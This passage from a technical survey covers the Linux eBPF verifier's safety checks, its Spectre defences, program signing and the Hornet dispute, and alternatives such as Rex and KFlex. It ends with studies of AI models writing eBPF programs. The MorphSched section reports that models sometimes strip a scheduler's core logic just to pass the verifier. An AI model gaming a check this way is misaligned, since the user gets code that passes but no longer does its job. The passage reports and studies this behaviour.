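Kernel helper functions are harder to confine because they also need the kernel's private data. Jin and colleagues rewrote helpers by hand so that those that mainly use the program's data work with offsets, as the program does, and those that mainly use kernel data start with a barrier, which keeps them from ever running on arguments from a wrong guess by the processor.

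On Katran, BeeBox increased processing time by 71% on average when it had to copy packet data into the region. A second version avoids most of this work by placing the network card's packet buffers in the region. Its overhead was 20%, compared with 112% for Linux's defences, but it suits only programs whose loader already has rights over the network card. For classic BPF programs that filter packets or system calls, BeeBox reduced throughput by less than 1%.

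The prototype runs on 64-bit x86 processors with Linux 6.1. It supports five types of map, but only 2 of the 42 common helper functions, 6 of the 14 for sockets and 1 of the 29 for XDP. Developers would have to convert the rest and decide for each map which data a user may see. A student familiar with the kernel took one day to convert three types of array map and three days to convert two types of hash map.

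### Gaps in Linux's defences

Linux's eBPF defences protect the program's own instructions, but a processor can also guess wrongly inside a helper. Jin and colleagues tested a helper that loads data from a packet after checking the offset. Even with Linux's defences on, a program could make the processor load from an address outside the packet. They had modified the kernel to make the wrong guess more likely, so they demonstrated the gap but not a complete attack. They report the same weakness in classic BPF, which ordinary users can still use to attach filters on systems that reserve eBPF for administrators.

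Spectre variant 2 exploits the processor's guess about the target of an indirect jump. The kernel has general defences against it, which the JIT compiler adds to the machine code of eBPF programs.

The verifier applies none of its speculation defences to programs loaded with `CAP_PERFMON`. Even a trustworthy developer could accidentally write a program that contains a vulnerable instruction sequence and processes data from an untrustworthy source.

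The existing barriers have had errors too. In June 2026, Nuoqi Gui reported that the verifier could omit a barrier against variant 4 when a program wrote to only part of an 8-byte stack slot. The verifier numbered the slot's bytes differently when it recorded a write than when it checked whether the write needed a barrier. If a program set the lower half of a slot to zero and then wrote to the upper half, the verifier checked the wrong bytes and added no barrier after the second write. The error affected loaders with `CAP_BPF` but without `CAP_PERFMON`, and Gui did not claim it was exploitable. An earlier repair to the same defence had introduced the error. Starovoitov applied the fix within a week.

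## Who may load a program, and can a signature replace trust in the verifier?

Horn could attack the kernel from an ordinary account because Linux at the time let every user load eBPF socket filters. When the `bpf` system call first appeared, only root could use it. According to a comment in the code, this restriction was temporary and would be lifted once a security audit found no problems.

Starovoitov (October 2015) wrote in *bpf: unprivileged* that it was time to "liberate eBPF from CAP_SYS_ADMIN", the capability that covers most administrator rights. He thought the only thing missing was a verifier check to stop programs from revealing the kernel addresses they handle, which help attackers find targets in memory.

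His patch made the verifier stricter for ordinary users. Their programs could not return pointers, store them in maps, compare them with anything but null, or do arithmetic on any except stack pointers. In an example from Starovoitov, a program may add each packet's length to a counter in a map but not the address of its context, because the user could then read that address from the map. Ordinary users could load only socket filters, and those could call only a few helpers.

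Starovoitov first proposed that unprivileged users be unable to load programs by default. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, suggested allowing it by default, and Starovoitov agreed. From Linux 4.4 on, every user could load socket filters unless an administrator set `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` to 1, which only a reboot could undo. At that point, fuzzing had found one verifier bug.

### How the default changed

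Four years later, Starovoitov opposed any extension of this access in response to a proposal for a device file, `/dev/bpf`, that would give eBPF rights to processes able to open it. In *bpf: unprivileged BPF access via /dev/bpf*, Starovoitov (2019) wrote that there were "zero known use cases" for loading without privileges. He argued that people needed "less privileged" loading, for system services that use eBPF but can give up the rest of root's rights.

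Andy Lutomirski wanted people the administrator doesn't trust to be able to use eBPF. He thought it had no major unprivileged users because the kernel supported so little. His examples included the copy of systemd that runs for each ordinary user, which has no special rights. When Starovoitov asked whether containers should be able to run arbitrary code from the internet, Lutomirski (2019) said yes, and named Sandstorm, a platform that already did this with the kernel's other isolation features. Lutomirski's *very rough draft of a bpf permission model* (2019) aimed to prevent eBPF users from tampering with other processes or reading other users' maps.

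The default changed in 2021. Borkmann added a build option that gives the same setting a new value, 2, which disables unprivileged loading but lets an administrator restore it. Ubuntu's kernel team prepared to adopt the option that May (Cascardo, 2021, *set CONFIG_BPF_UNPRIV_DEFAULT_OFF=y*). Late that year, Pawan Gupta enabled it by default in Linux itself. His commit cited the risk of speculative execution attacks on processors without mitigations and the many distributions that had already disabled unprivileged loading. Red Hat also reserves eBPF for root.

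Lutomirski's argument is hard to test under this default, because an application that needs every administrator to change a security setting is unlikely to spread even if it is useful.

### CAP_BPF and tokens

Linux 5.8 introduced the "less privileged" loading that Starovoitov wanted, in the form of a capability called `CAP_BPF`. It combines with other capabilities as follows:

| Loader's rights | What the loader may do |
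|---|---|
| None, where the administrator allows it | Load small programs of a few types, mainly socket filters |
| `CAP_BPF` | Create all types of map and load larger programs, with loops and function calls |
| `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | Load networking programs, such as those for XDP |
| `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON` | Load tracing programs, read kernel memory and skip the defences against speculation |
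| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Do all of this, and overwrite the memory of observed processes |

Holders of these capabilities are still powerful. Starovoitov compared `CAP_BPF` with `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, which lets its holder shut down a server's network connection. He considered that just as bad as crashing the machine. Lutomirski had suggested that services could instead ask a small privileged process to load programs for them. Starovoitov replied that three projects had tried to delegate eBPF operations and all had failed, because a central service couldn't keep up with rapid changes in the kernel, the loading library libbpf and the compiler.

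A process can be root in a container with its own user namespace without having any rights over the host, so `CAP_BPF` held only in that namespace has no effect by itself. Linux 6.9 added BPF tokens to solve this. The administrator mounts a BPF file system for the container and lists the commands, map types and program types to allow. A process in the container creates a token from that file system and passes it with each `bpf` call. The kernel then accepts the process's capabilities inside the container for the operations on the list. Developers intended tokens for containers that the administrator trusts, and the verifier still checks programs loaded with them.

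### Why an eBPF program is hard to sign

Capabilities determine which processes may load programs, but they don't restrain someone who has taken over root. Garrett (2026), in *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)*, explains that processors keep even root's ordinary programs out of kernel memory. But root could traditionally get round this by loading a kernel module to make arbitrary changes. Linux can prevent this by accepting only signed modules. eBPF also lets root put code into the kernel, so some operators want eBPF programs to be signed too.

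A signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a file's exact bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single bit makes the check fail. But the bytes of an eBPF program normally change before the kernel loads it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* explains:

- libbpf inserts handles for the program's maps, which differ on every run.
- It adjusts the positions of fields in kernel structures, using the running kernel's BTF.
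- References to kernel functions and variables become numbers or addresses that are valid only on that kernel.
- The program's global variables become maps, which libbpf creates and fills during loading.

Suppose a program reads a field that was at offset 16 when the developer compiled it but is at offset 24 on the user's kernel. libbpf has to change the load instruction, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The developer can't sign the adjusted version in advance without knowing which kernel the user runs.

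### Signing a loader instead

The solution is to sign a small eBPF program, called the loader, that makes these adjustments itself. Its own instructions are the same on every kernel. The real programs, with the instructions for adjusting them, lie in a map as plain data. In the current design, loading works like this:

1. A tool creates the map and marks it as exclusive, so that only a program with the loader's hash can use it. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data.) It then fills the map and freezes it against further changes from user space.
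2. The tool submits the loader with its signature and names a keyring, a collection of public keys.
3. The kernel appends the map's contents to the loader's instructions and checks the signature over both.
4. Security modules, the parts of the kernel that enforce access policies, can refuse the load.
5. The verifier checks the loader. Once the loader runs, it adjusts the real programs and submits them, and the verifier checks each of those as well.

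If a process can supply its own keys, a valid signature shows only that the process signed what it loaded. The design therefore includes a keyring just for eBPF, which the operator fills and locks early in boot. The operator can choose at boot to have the kernel refuse keys supplied by the loading process until the next reboot.

Linux still accepts unsigned programs unless a security module rejects them. An operator can require signatures by writing such a module as an eBPF program.

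### The dispute over who checks the payload

The first version of this scheme, by KP Singh, reached users in Linux 6.18. It protected the map differently. Write *I* for the loader's instructions, *D* for the map's contents and H(*D*) for their hash. The two versions sign

Linux 6.18: Sig(I), where I contains H(D)
Since July 2026: Sig(I ‖ D),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. In the 6.18 scheme, the kernel checked only the loader's signature. The loader then compared the map with the stored hash when it ran. Anyone who altered *D* would also have to alter the hash in *I*, which would invalidate the signature.

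Security module developers objected to the timing. The kernel consulted their modules after checking the loader but before the loader had checked the map. A module could therefore log a successful verification that failed a moment later. Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reports how both sides argued:

- Singh asked which security policy needed the extra information, since a module could already refuse every program without a signature. He considered the scheme equivalent to signing everything, because libbpf generates the loader and the eBPF maintainers look after libbpf in the kernel's source tree.
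- Paul Moore, who maintains the security module framework, had no single policy in mind. He wanted users to be able to write their own, based on a finished check.
- Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, where one signature covers both the data and the code that unpacks it. He added that security modules also make decisions about kernel modules before those have finished loading.
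- James Bottomley answered that the code for loading kernel modules is part of the kernel, while libbpf's loaders aren't.

Blaise Boscaccy of Microsoft wrote Hornet, a security module that checks the map itself. In *Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, Boscaccy (2026) was concerned about a possible attack on the hash as well as the truthfulness of logs. The kernel could calculate and store a map's hash while the map was still open to changes. If an attacker then replaced the contents and froze the map, the loader might compare the old hash and accept the new contents. Moore also pointed out that because each loader carried its own check, administrators who received a loader from a supplier would have to examine its bytecode to be sure the check was there and correct.

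Moore merged Hornet into the security modules' development branch in May 2026, although Starovoitov had formally rejected it. In June, Torvalds ordered its removal from linux-next, the tree that combines changes for the next release. In the thread *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, Moore (2026) objected that Hornet changed no eBPF code and called a single map function, while parts of the networking code went much further. Torvalds (2026) later wrote there that he wasn't competent to judge between the two methods and had to rely on the maintainers. He saw no reason for Hornet to look inside eBPF maps, and no point in a module checking whether a signature had passed, since a program whose signature failed wouldn't load.

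Torvalds's second point holds for invalid signatures but not for missing ones, because the kernel loads unsigned programs by default. His point also doesn't address the 6.18 scheme's timing problem.

Six days later, the eBPF side made the change its critics had asked for. Borkmann (2026), in *Verify signed loader metadata at load time*, acknowledged that the kernel "never actually attests" that the map's contents are the ones the developer signed. His patches moved that check into the kernel, which performs it before consulting the security modules. Moore was surprised because Singh and Starovoitov had argued strongly against this approach. He called the change a significant improvement and noted that Boscaccy had posted much the same scheme in September 2025. According to the kernel's patch-tracking bot, the eBPF maintainers accepted the patches and the design document on 8 July.

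The new design therefore leaves out Hornet itself but adopts most of what it proposed. The remaining practical difference is that Boscaccy's patches also connected Hornet to IPE, an existing security module with a ready-made policy language. IPE could use the new signature results too, but according to the design document, no such module does so yet.

### Who made it and what it does

A signature identifies who approved a program, whereas the verifier examines how the program behaves. Suppose an operator allows only signed programs and keeps the key safe. Four cases show how the two checks differ:

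| Program | Signature check | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's program writes past the end of a map value | Accepts | Rejects |
| An intruder's program exploits a bug in the verifier | Rejects | Accepts |
| An intruder's tracing program reads passwords from kernel memory | Rejects | Accepts |
| The operator's firewall drops the wrong packets | Accepts | Accepts |

Signatures reduce how much depends on the verifier's soundness. The exploits for the verifier's known bugs needed carefully constructed programs, and if signatures were required, an attacker would have to get such a program signed. But if signed programs could skip the verifier, an accidental bug in one could crash the machine, as it can in a kernel module.

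A signature also proves less when software generates programs at run time. In slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Singh warns that requiring a signature on everything would break Cilium and the tracing tool bpftrace, which both work this way. In *Signed BPF programs*, Høiland-Jørgensen (2025) asked how a loader with fixed hashes could work for them. Singh (2025) answered that the kernel can't be the only trusted component. One of his proposals is to trust the generating tool if it comes from a disk partition with a verified signature. The signer would then have approved the tool without seeing the program, so only the verifier would examine the code that runs.

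Neither check protects a program after loading. *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* (2026) reports that the systemd developer Christian Brauner wants a way to stop others from removing eBPF security programs or changing the programs' private data.

### What the verifier is for when every loader is trusted

Most people who load eBPF programs today could already do serious harm to the machine, so for them the verifier mainly catches mistakes. Even a trusted developer can forget a null check or a packet bounds check.

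The verifier also limits what an attacker gains by taking over a service. If the service has only `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the attacker can redirect its traffic but can't overwrite kernel memory, as long as the verifier is sound. A verifier bug would turn those limited rights into full control. The same applies to a container with a BPF token. The verifier matters less for a service that runs as root, unless the operator also uses signatures and other measures to keep root out of the kernel.

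Rejecting a safe program does more harm to the operator when it comes from a trusted loader than when it comes from a stranger. For example, if the verifier rejects a safe program from Cilium, the operator's cluster can be disconnected. This may be why the maintainers keep accepting changes that make the verifier more precise, even though such changes have repeatedly introduced soundness bugs.

Some operators now combine both checks. In November 2026, Cisco and OpenAI released Shirudo, an open-source security platform (Linuxiac, *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform*, 2026). It distributes eBPF programs that block attacks on newly discovered kernel bugs until the operator can install a patched kernel. *shirudo*, by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, describes an eBPF security program that controls every `bpf` call, including root's, from early in the boot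 process. AI agents draft the blocking programs and the operator signs them. The developers consider 24 hours too long to wait for protection against a critical bug and aim for a few hours at most, so the operator has little time to check every memory access by hand before signing.

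## Could a safe language or run-time checks replace the verifier?

If the operator trusts nearly everyone who loads eBPF programs, the kernel might not need to analyse bytecode. A compiler could rule out most accidental errors before a program reaches the kernel, and run-time checks could catch the rest. In 2023, Jia and colleagues argued that Linux should replace the verifier with this combination because the verifier keeps growing, programs call more and more kernel code that it doesn't examine, and developers struggle to get safe programs past it.

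### Do the three reasons hold up?

The verifier grew from 5,245 lines of code in Linux 5.0 to 15,274 in Linux 6.9, five years later (Lim and Han, *SafeBPF*, 2024). This growth matters because most of the documented soundness errors came from changes meant to make the verifier faster or more precise. Jia and colleagues found 40 security-related fixes from 2021 and 2022, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers. But five of the verifier fixes were for leaks of kernel addresses, which matter much less now that ordinary users can't load programs.

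The argument about helpers is stronger. In Linux 5.18, 52% of the helpers could call at least 30 other kernel functions, directly or indirectly, and 35% could call at least 500. One helper, `bpf_sys_bpf`, could call more than 4,800. Jia and colleagues crashed the kernel by passing this helper a structure that contained a null pointer. This worked because the verifier checked the structure itself but not the pointers inside it.

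However, a Rust program that calls the same helper runs the same C code. A safer language can replace only the helpers that make up for eBPF's limits. By one count there are 16 of these, including `bpf_strtol`, whose faulty contract let programs change read-only maps. For the rest, a Rust wrapper can reject null pointers, but a better contract for the verifier could often do the same.

The evidence on false rejections depends on which rejections researchers study. For their later work on Rex, the group examined 72 commits in which developers had changed a program because of the verifier, and judged every original program safe. Zheng and colleagues classed most of the rejections they studied as program bugs. The Rex sample contains only workarounds and the Zheng sample includes deliberately faulty tests, so neither shows how often the verifier rejects safe programs in daily work.

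### Rex: the compiler as checker

Jia, Qin and colleagues, in *Rex* (2025), turned the proposal into a working system for Linux 6.11. Programmers write extensions in Rust, a language whose compiler tracks who owns each object and how long references to it remain valid. Rust normally lets programmers bypass some checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, but Rex forbids these blocks in extensions. It also forbids features that would let a program skip the automatic release of an object. (Another project, Aya, compiles Rust to eBPF bytecode, but its programs still have to pass the verifier.)

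The kernel receives machine code, from which it can't redo the compiler's safety checks. In the 2023 proposal, a trusted compiler therefore signs each extension and the kernel checks the signature. The 2025 design assumes that a trusted user with root rights loads code from a trusted compiler. The kernel maps the code into memory and fills in the addresses of helpers and maps, without checking whether the code is safe.

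Extensions reach the kernel through a Rust library called the kernel crate. When a helper needs a buffer and its size, the library takes the size from the buffer's type, so the programmer can't pass the wrong one. The library represents a packet as a slice, which is a pointer combined with a length, and Rust compares each index with that length at run time. Run-time checks also work when safety depends on how two numbers are related. The Linux verifier has to reject the earlier example of copying *n* bytes to position 8 − *n*, but a run-time check uses the actual end of the copy and allows it.

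Suppose instead that an extension reads byte 60 of a 50-byte packet:

1. The slice check fails and the extension panics, Rust's term for stopping on an error.
2. Rex releases the locks and references that the extension holds. It keeps a list of them during execution, since Rust's usual clean-up can fail or run code written by the extension's author.
3. The kernel restores the stack pointer it saved at the start and returns a default error code.
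4. It removes the extension, its maps and any other Rex extensions that share those maps.

The eBPF verifier would have rejected this program before it handled any packets. In Rex, the missing check may go unnoticed until a short packet arrives, and the whole extension then stops working. An attacker who found such a packet might be able to switch off a firewall. Missing packet checks were among the most common mistakes that Zheng and colleagues found.

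Rex uses the same clean-up when an extension runs too long. A timer on each processor compares the extension's running time with the kernel's default threshold for RCU stalls. If the extension is inside a helper, Rex waits for the helper to return, so it can't stop a helper that hangs. It also can't interrupt extensions that run in hardware interrupt handlers. The compiler adds up the stack requirements of all functions in advance. If the extension contains recursion or indirect calls, the compiler inserts a stack check before each call instead.

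### What Rex gains and what it has to trust

The Rex developers rewrote BMC, an eBPF cache that answers requests for the key-value store Memcached inside the kernel. The eBPF version has 513 lines of C and is split into seven programs to stay within the verifier's limits, while the Rex version has 326 lines of Rust. On eight processor cores, the Rex version handled 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for eBPF and 365,000 for Memcached alone. The Rex version didn't have to pass data between seven programs, which saved more time than its extra checks took.

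This comparison covers a single program, rewritten by people who knew Rex well, and BMC was written when the verifier's limits were lower. Part of the difference in length may also arise because loops are shorter to write in Rust. In small tests, an empty extension took about the same time in both systems, but acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF. Map lookups were also a few nanoseconds slower in Rex.

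Rex removes the verifier from the trusted computing base but adds the Rust compiler and its tools, the kernel crate and the run-time system. The kernel crate has about 3,500 lines, of which 360 are unsafe Rust, and the run-time system and loader add 2,200 lines of C. The compiler is far larger than the verifier. Lim and Han put the Rust ecosystem at about 1.6 million lines of code. With eBPF, the verifier checks the compiler's output, so a clang bug usually leads to a rejected program or one that behaves incorrectly but safely, whereas nothing checks the Rust compiler's output in Rex.

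That may be acceptable for Rex's intended users. A programmer is unlikely to trigger an obscure compiler bug by accident, but an attacker could search for one. So the Rex developers aim to prevent mistakes, not attacks, and recommend keeping eBPF for small programs such as packet filters.

### KFlex: two kinds of memory, two kinds of check

*Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, 2024) describes KFlex, a system that keeps the verifier but gives it less to prove. KFlex separates the kernel's memory from the extension's own memory, called its heap. The verifier still checks every use of a kernel object, because an error there can crash the machine. Errors in the heap harm only the extension and any process that shares the heap, as long as no heap access reaches memory outside it.

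KFlex keeps accesses inside the heap by adding the lower bits of a pointer to the heap's starting address. BeeBox uses the same kind of calculation against speculative execution. If a 256-byte heap starts at 256, the invalid address 524 becomes 256 + 12 = 268. A valid address stays the same. The calculation doesn't report the error, so the extension may overwrite its own data and continue.

KFlex adds a read from a fixed address to each iteration of a loop unless the verifier can show that the loop ends. To stop the extension, the kernel changes that address to zero, and the next read causes a fault. The verifier has already computed which locks and references the extension can hold at that instruction, so the kernel can release them. This lets programs walk through linked lists of any length and hold several KFlex locks at once. However, each iteration must release any kernel resources it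 acquires, and the kernel takes seconds to detect a loop that doesn't end.

KFlex's data structures had 9% lower throughput and 32% higher latency on average than the same structures in an unchecked kernel module. The verifier's range analysis made 76% of the address checks on pointer arithmetic unnecessary. That figure excludes the checks KFlex always needs on pointers newly loaded from memory.

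KFlex's Memcached achieved 1.23 to 2.83 times the throughput of BMC, and its advantage grew with the share of writes. BMC passes writes to the ordinary Memcached process because it can't allocate memory for them. KFlex handles them in the kernel, where it also bypasses much of the usual network code. The speedup therefore shows what developers can do with fewer restrictions, but it doesn't show that run-time checks add little overhead. A version of Redis, another key-value store, ran 1.61 to 2.14 times as fast in KFlex as a multi-threaded version did outside the kernel.

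KFlex runs existing eBPF programs unchanged but keeps the verifier's false rejections for code that uses kernel objects. The Rex developers object to this, and in an earlier version of their paper, *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, they make the same objection to BCF, which asks for a proof when the verifier can't show that a program is safe.

### Putting the whole program in a sandbox

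Run-time checks can also guard against the verifier's own mistakes. Lim, Han and Pasquier (2023), in *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing*, built SandBPF, which masks the address of every read and write after the JIT compiler has produced the machine code. In their example, a 2,048-byte region starts at hexadecimal address DEADB800 and a program tries to access DEAF1234. SandBPF keeps the lowest 11 bits, 234, and adds them to the start of the region to get DEADBA34, an address inside the region. It also checks that every call goes to a helper the program may use.

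SandBPF stopped published exploits for two verifier bugs, one of them CVE-2021-3490. The exploits still got past the verifier, but their accesses landed inside the sandbox. With SandBPF, web servers handled up to 10% fewer requests per second. In tests that did little except send network traffic, performance fell by 4% to 31%.

SafeBPF can use a feature of newer Arm processors instead of masks. The processor stores a small tag with each block of memory and another in each pointer, and it detects any access where the two tags don't match. Lim, Han and others report at most 4% overhead on larger benchmarks.

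The verifier is still necessary. A mask keeps a program's memory accesses inside its region, but the program can still pass the wrong kind of object to a helper, fail to release a lock or run forever. Kernel objects are also outside the sandbox. SandBPF copies them in and out, which takes time, while SafeBPF doesn't protect objects that a program gets from helpers.

| Design | Checked before running | Checked while running | Main trusted parts besides the kernel's own functions | Rejected at load or build time | Run-time cost |
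|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux eBPF | Memory, types, resources and most loops, in bytecode | A few operations, some loops, arena accesses | Verifier, JIT compiler | Programs the verifier can't show to be safe | Very low for most programs |
| Rex | Types, ownership and forbidden features, in Rust source | Slice bounds, running time, some stack use | Rust tools, kernel crate, run-time system | Programs that break Rust's or Rex's rules | None visible in BMC; about 50 ns more per lock |
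| KFlex | Use of kernel memory and functions, in bytecode | Heap accesses, loops that may not end | Verifier, JIT compiler, run-time system | Programs whose use of kernel objects the verifier can't show to be safe | 9% less throughput than unchecked code |
| SandBPF | Same as Linux | All memory accesses and calls | Code that inserts the checks; verifier for other properties | Same as Linux | 0–10% on web servers, 4–31% in network tests |
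| SafeBPF | Same as Linux | Accesses to the program's own data and maps | Sandbox code; verifier for other properties | Same as Linux | Up to 4% on larger benchmarks |

### Why not WebAssembly?

Some developers would rather replace eBPF with WebAssembly, which can already confine hostile code in web browsers. In a 2024 discussion among LWN readers, one supporter pointed out that WebAssembly systems can give a program a budget of "fuel", deduct from it at function calls and backward jumps, and stop the program when the fuel runs out. The supporter thought a basic version for the kernel would take a month to write, though getting it accepted could take years.

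Manifault (2024), in *The state of eBPF*, replied for the eBPF side that nobody had a working version to compare. The example the supporter had linked to was four years old, came with a warning to run only trusted programs, and could freeze some kernels. Manifault also asked how WebAssembly would stop a program where timers don't work, and how it would store kernel pointers safely. Fuel solves the timer problem because the program does the counting itself, much as it does with the hidden counter in eBPF's `may_goto` loops. But something would still have to release the program's locks and references when it is stopped.

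Pointers are a harder problem for WebAssembly. It normally gives a program one block of memory and checks that accesses stay inside it, while eBPF programs follow typed pointers to objects all over the kernel. To read those objects, a WebAssembly program would need a copy of each one or a kernel function to call for each access. Letting it follow the pointers directly would require something like the eBPF verifier to check them.

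### The maintainers' answer

The eBPF maintainers have kept the verifier and moved some of its work to run time. According to Alden, Starovoitov presented two additions in 2024 as part of this change: `cond_break`, which ends loops with a run-time check, and arenas.

An arena is a region of up to 4 gigabytes that an eBPF program can share with an ordinary process. Programs can build lists, trees and other structures there without waiting for kernel developers to add a new kind of map. The machine code treats the lower 32 bits of an arena pointer as an offset from the start of the region, so the verifier doesn't need to work out the pointer's range. As in KFlex, a wrong offset can damage the program's own data but not the kernel's. Dwivedi and colleagues consider arenas equivalent to KFlex's heaps except for the size limit. Linux has also adopted KFlex's initial support for cancelling programs.

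The verifier still protects packets, ordinary map values and kernel objects. Starovoitov wanted to add run-time protection for locks too, because a bug in the verifier's lock checks could let a program deadlock the kernel. With run-time deadlock detection as a second defence, the verifier could relax its rule that a program may hold only one lock at a time. Dan Williams, who worked on both the 2023 paper and Rex, also treats the choice as unsettled in *Specialization and Extension*, which presents eBPF and Rex side by side and lists where to enforce safety as a question for discussion.

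## What does eBPF show about running code written by AI models?

AI models already write eBPF programs, from short tracing scripts to complete task schedulers. These programs have to pass the same verifier as any others. Researchers have measured how often the verifier accepts them and how often the accepted ones do what the user wanted.

### From an English request to a tracing program

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *KEN*, a system that turns an English request into a script for bpftrace, which compiles it to eBPF. They tested it with GPT-4 on 40 requests. If the verifier rejected a program, KEN added the error message to the prompt and the model tried again, for up to three attempts in total. As a second check, a language model wrote conditions that the program should satisfy, and a solver tested whether they held on every path.

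| Setup | Correct | Accepted but wrong | No accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 30% | 2.5% | 67.5% |
| With error messages and retries | 60% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| With the second check as well | 77.5% | 5% | 17.5% |
| With example programs as well | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

Across 40 requests, retries doubled the number of correct programs but also raised the number of wrong programs that passed the verifier from one to three. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but the increase is plausible because error messages help the model satisfy the verifier, and the verifier doesn't compare the program with the request.

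KEN's worked example shows that the second check can cause an error. A user asked for a list of new TCP connections over IPv4 and IPv6, with port numbers in the processor's byte order. Network protocols store the two bytes of a port number in the opposite order from x86 processors, so port 443 appears as 47,873 unless the program swaps them. The model's first program swapped neither port. The model-written conditions required swapping both, so the second program did, and it passed the check. But Linux already stores the source port in the processor's order, so the second program printed the wrong source port where the first had printed the right one. The second program also formatted every address as IPv4.

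The group presented the system again in *Kgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The slides, *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, list missing IPv6 support and wrong port order as mistakes in programs that pass the compiler and the verifier.

### Repairing rejected programs

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues, who collected the 235 rejections described earlier, tested whether models could repair rejected programs. They prepared 75 tasks, 35 of them reduced from open-source projects such as Cilium. The model received the rejected program with either the verifier's log or the output of bpfix, which shows where in the program a fact the verifier needed was lost. A repair counted only if it passed the verifier, a functional test and a check that the source kept its intended meaning.

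| Model and input | Passed the verifier, first attempt | Correct, first attempt | Correct after one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, verifier log | 53 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, bpfix | 64 | 38 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2, verifier log | 64 | 28 | 47 |
| GLM 5.2, bpfix | 69 | 38 | 52 |

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, repaired none of the programs from the log and 8 with bpfix.

Better error messages help, but many of the repairs the verifier accepted were wrong. With the verifier's log, Qwen3.6 produced 53 repairs that passed the verifier, and 31 of them failed a later test. With bpfix, 64 passed the verifier and 26 of them failed the later test.

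### Translating C into Rust

*Heimdall* tests stronger models on a different task, translating 51 eBPF programs from C to Rust. Four coding agents, running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first worked without special tools. The verifier accepted 36 to 49 of the translations, depending on the model, but only 6 to 11 were equivalent to the original. A solver tests equivalence by comparing the two programs' return values, maps and output for all modelled inputs, assuming that helper calls succeed. Some differences may be harmless, such as when a translation keeps a value in a map where the original used a global variable.

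The agents then received feedback from every check, including inputs for which the original program and its translation behaved differently. The verifier accepted all 51 translations from every model, and 36 to 50 of each model's translations were equivalent to the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23 minutes and $3.94 per program.

### Writing whole schedulers

A scheduler decides which task runs on which processor and when. Since Linux 6.12, eBPF programs can take over this job through an interface called sched_ext. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked the coding agent Claude Code to write a very simple scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and 221 calls to the model, and cost $6. Another produced only pseudocode, and the third produced a program that traces the scheduler instead of replacing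 it.

The researchers then built SchedCP, a framework that gives agents profiling tools and a library of existing schedulers. An agent using it could write a scheduler in 2.5 minutes for $0.45. The tasks were different, though, so the saving is only a rough figure. SchedCP also checks for unfairness and starvation, in which a task never gets to run, because the verifier checks for neither.

By late 2026, passing the verifier was no longer the main difficulty. In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write schedulers for particular workloads, such as a Redis server that shares its machine with heavy computation. Of 69 attempts, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 passed but missed the performance target, and 24 met it. The researchers took these counts from a successful run for each case where they had one, so the overall failure rate was probably higher. The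 final schedulers outperformed Linux's default in all 120 combinations of machine and workload, by 26.5% on average.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways models go wrong during repairs. They keep adding redundant checks, which slow the scheduler, or they remove the policy's core logic just to satisfy the verifier. When repairs stall in either of these ways, MorphSched returns to an earlier version and gives the model a summary of what failed.

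The performance target must also be chosen carefully, because a scheduler can make Redis fast by hardly running anything else. MorphSched therefore requires other programs to keep a set share of their normal speed. In one test, Redis's 99th-percentile response time fell by 22.8%, while the competing program kept 89% of its throughput.

*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) lets the model do much less. The verifier checks a set of scheduling policies in advance, and the model only chooses one by number. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave an invalid answer in 16 of 48 decisions, including "0.3" when the options were 0 and 1. An invalid choice is harmless because the scheduler falls back to the kernel's default. It did so on all 60,217 calls when the researchers pointed it at an empty slot. With a stronger prompt, the model always gave a valid number, but it chose the same one under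 high and low load, so it was right only half the time.

### Patches and emergency fixes

*BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports on Starovoitov's talk at a 2026 kernel developers' summit, quoting a description of it as "less of a presentation, more of a scream of realization". He proposed changes to keep BPF from becoming obsolete as language models and coding agents transform programming.

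In July, Starovoitov complained about unreviewed AI-generated patches. These create far more work for other people than model-written eBPF programs do, because the kernel checks an eBPF program automatically, while a maintainer has to read a patch to the verifier itself. Starovoitov's rule that bug fixes must include a program that reproduces the bug at least gives maintainers something to run before they start reading.

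The security platform Shirudo uses eBPF programs for urgent fixes. The kernel runs such a program at a hook before a sensitive operation, and the program can refuse it. Cloudflare had already described using eBPF security programs to protect against kernel vulnerabilities that were not yet patched. Borkmann and Fastabend want AI agents to write Shirudo's programs and consider agents much better at working directly with code, so they gave the platform no configuration language.

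A fix of this kind can act only where the kernel has a hook. According to *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, LWN's report on a 2026 talk by Fastabend, the method won't be fully effective until the kernel has more hooks. The verifier can't determine whether a program blocks the attack or whether it also blocks legitimate work, so the operator has to test for both before signing the program.

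### A check that ignores the author

All of these systems use the ordinary verifier. It examines only bytecode and type information, so the verdict is the same whether a person, a language model or a random generator wrote the program. This is useful for code that a model has just written, which has no track record and which perhaps nobody has read.

Whether the verifier accepts a program depends on the privileges of the process that loads it. If an agent loads programs with `CAP_PERFMON`, the verifier skips its defences against speculative execution and lets programs read leftover data on the stack. An operator who wants the strictest check on model-written programs should therefore give the loading process as few privileges as possible.

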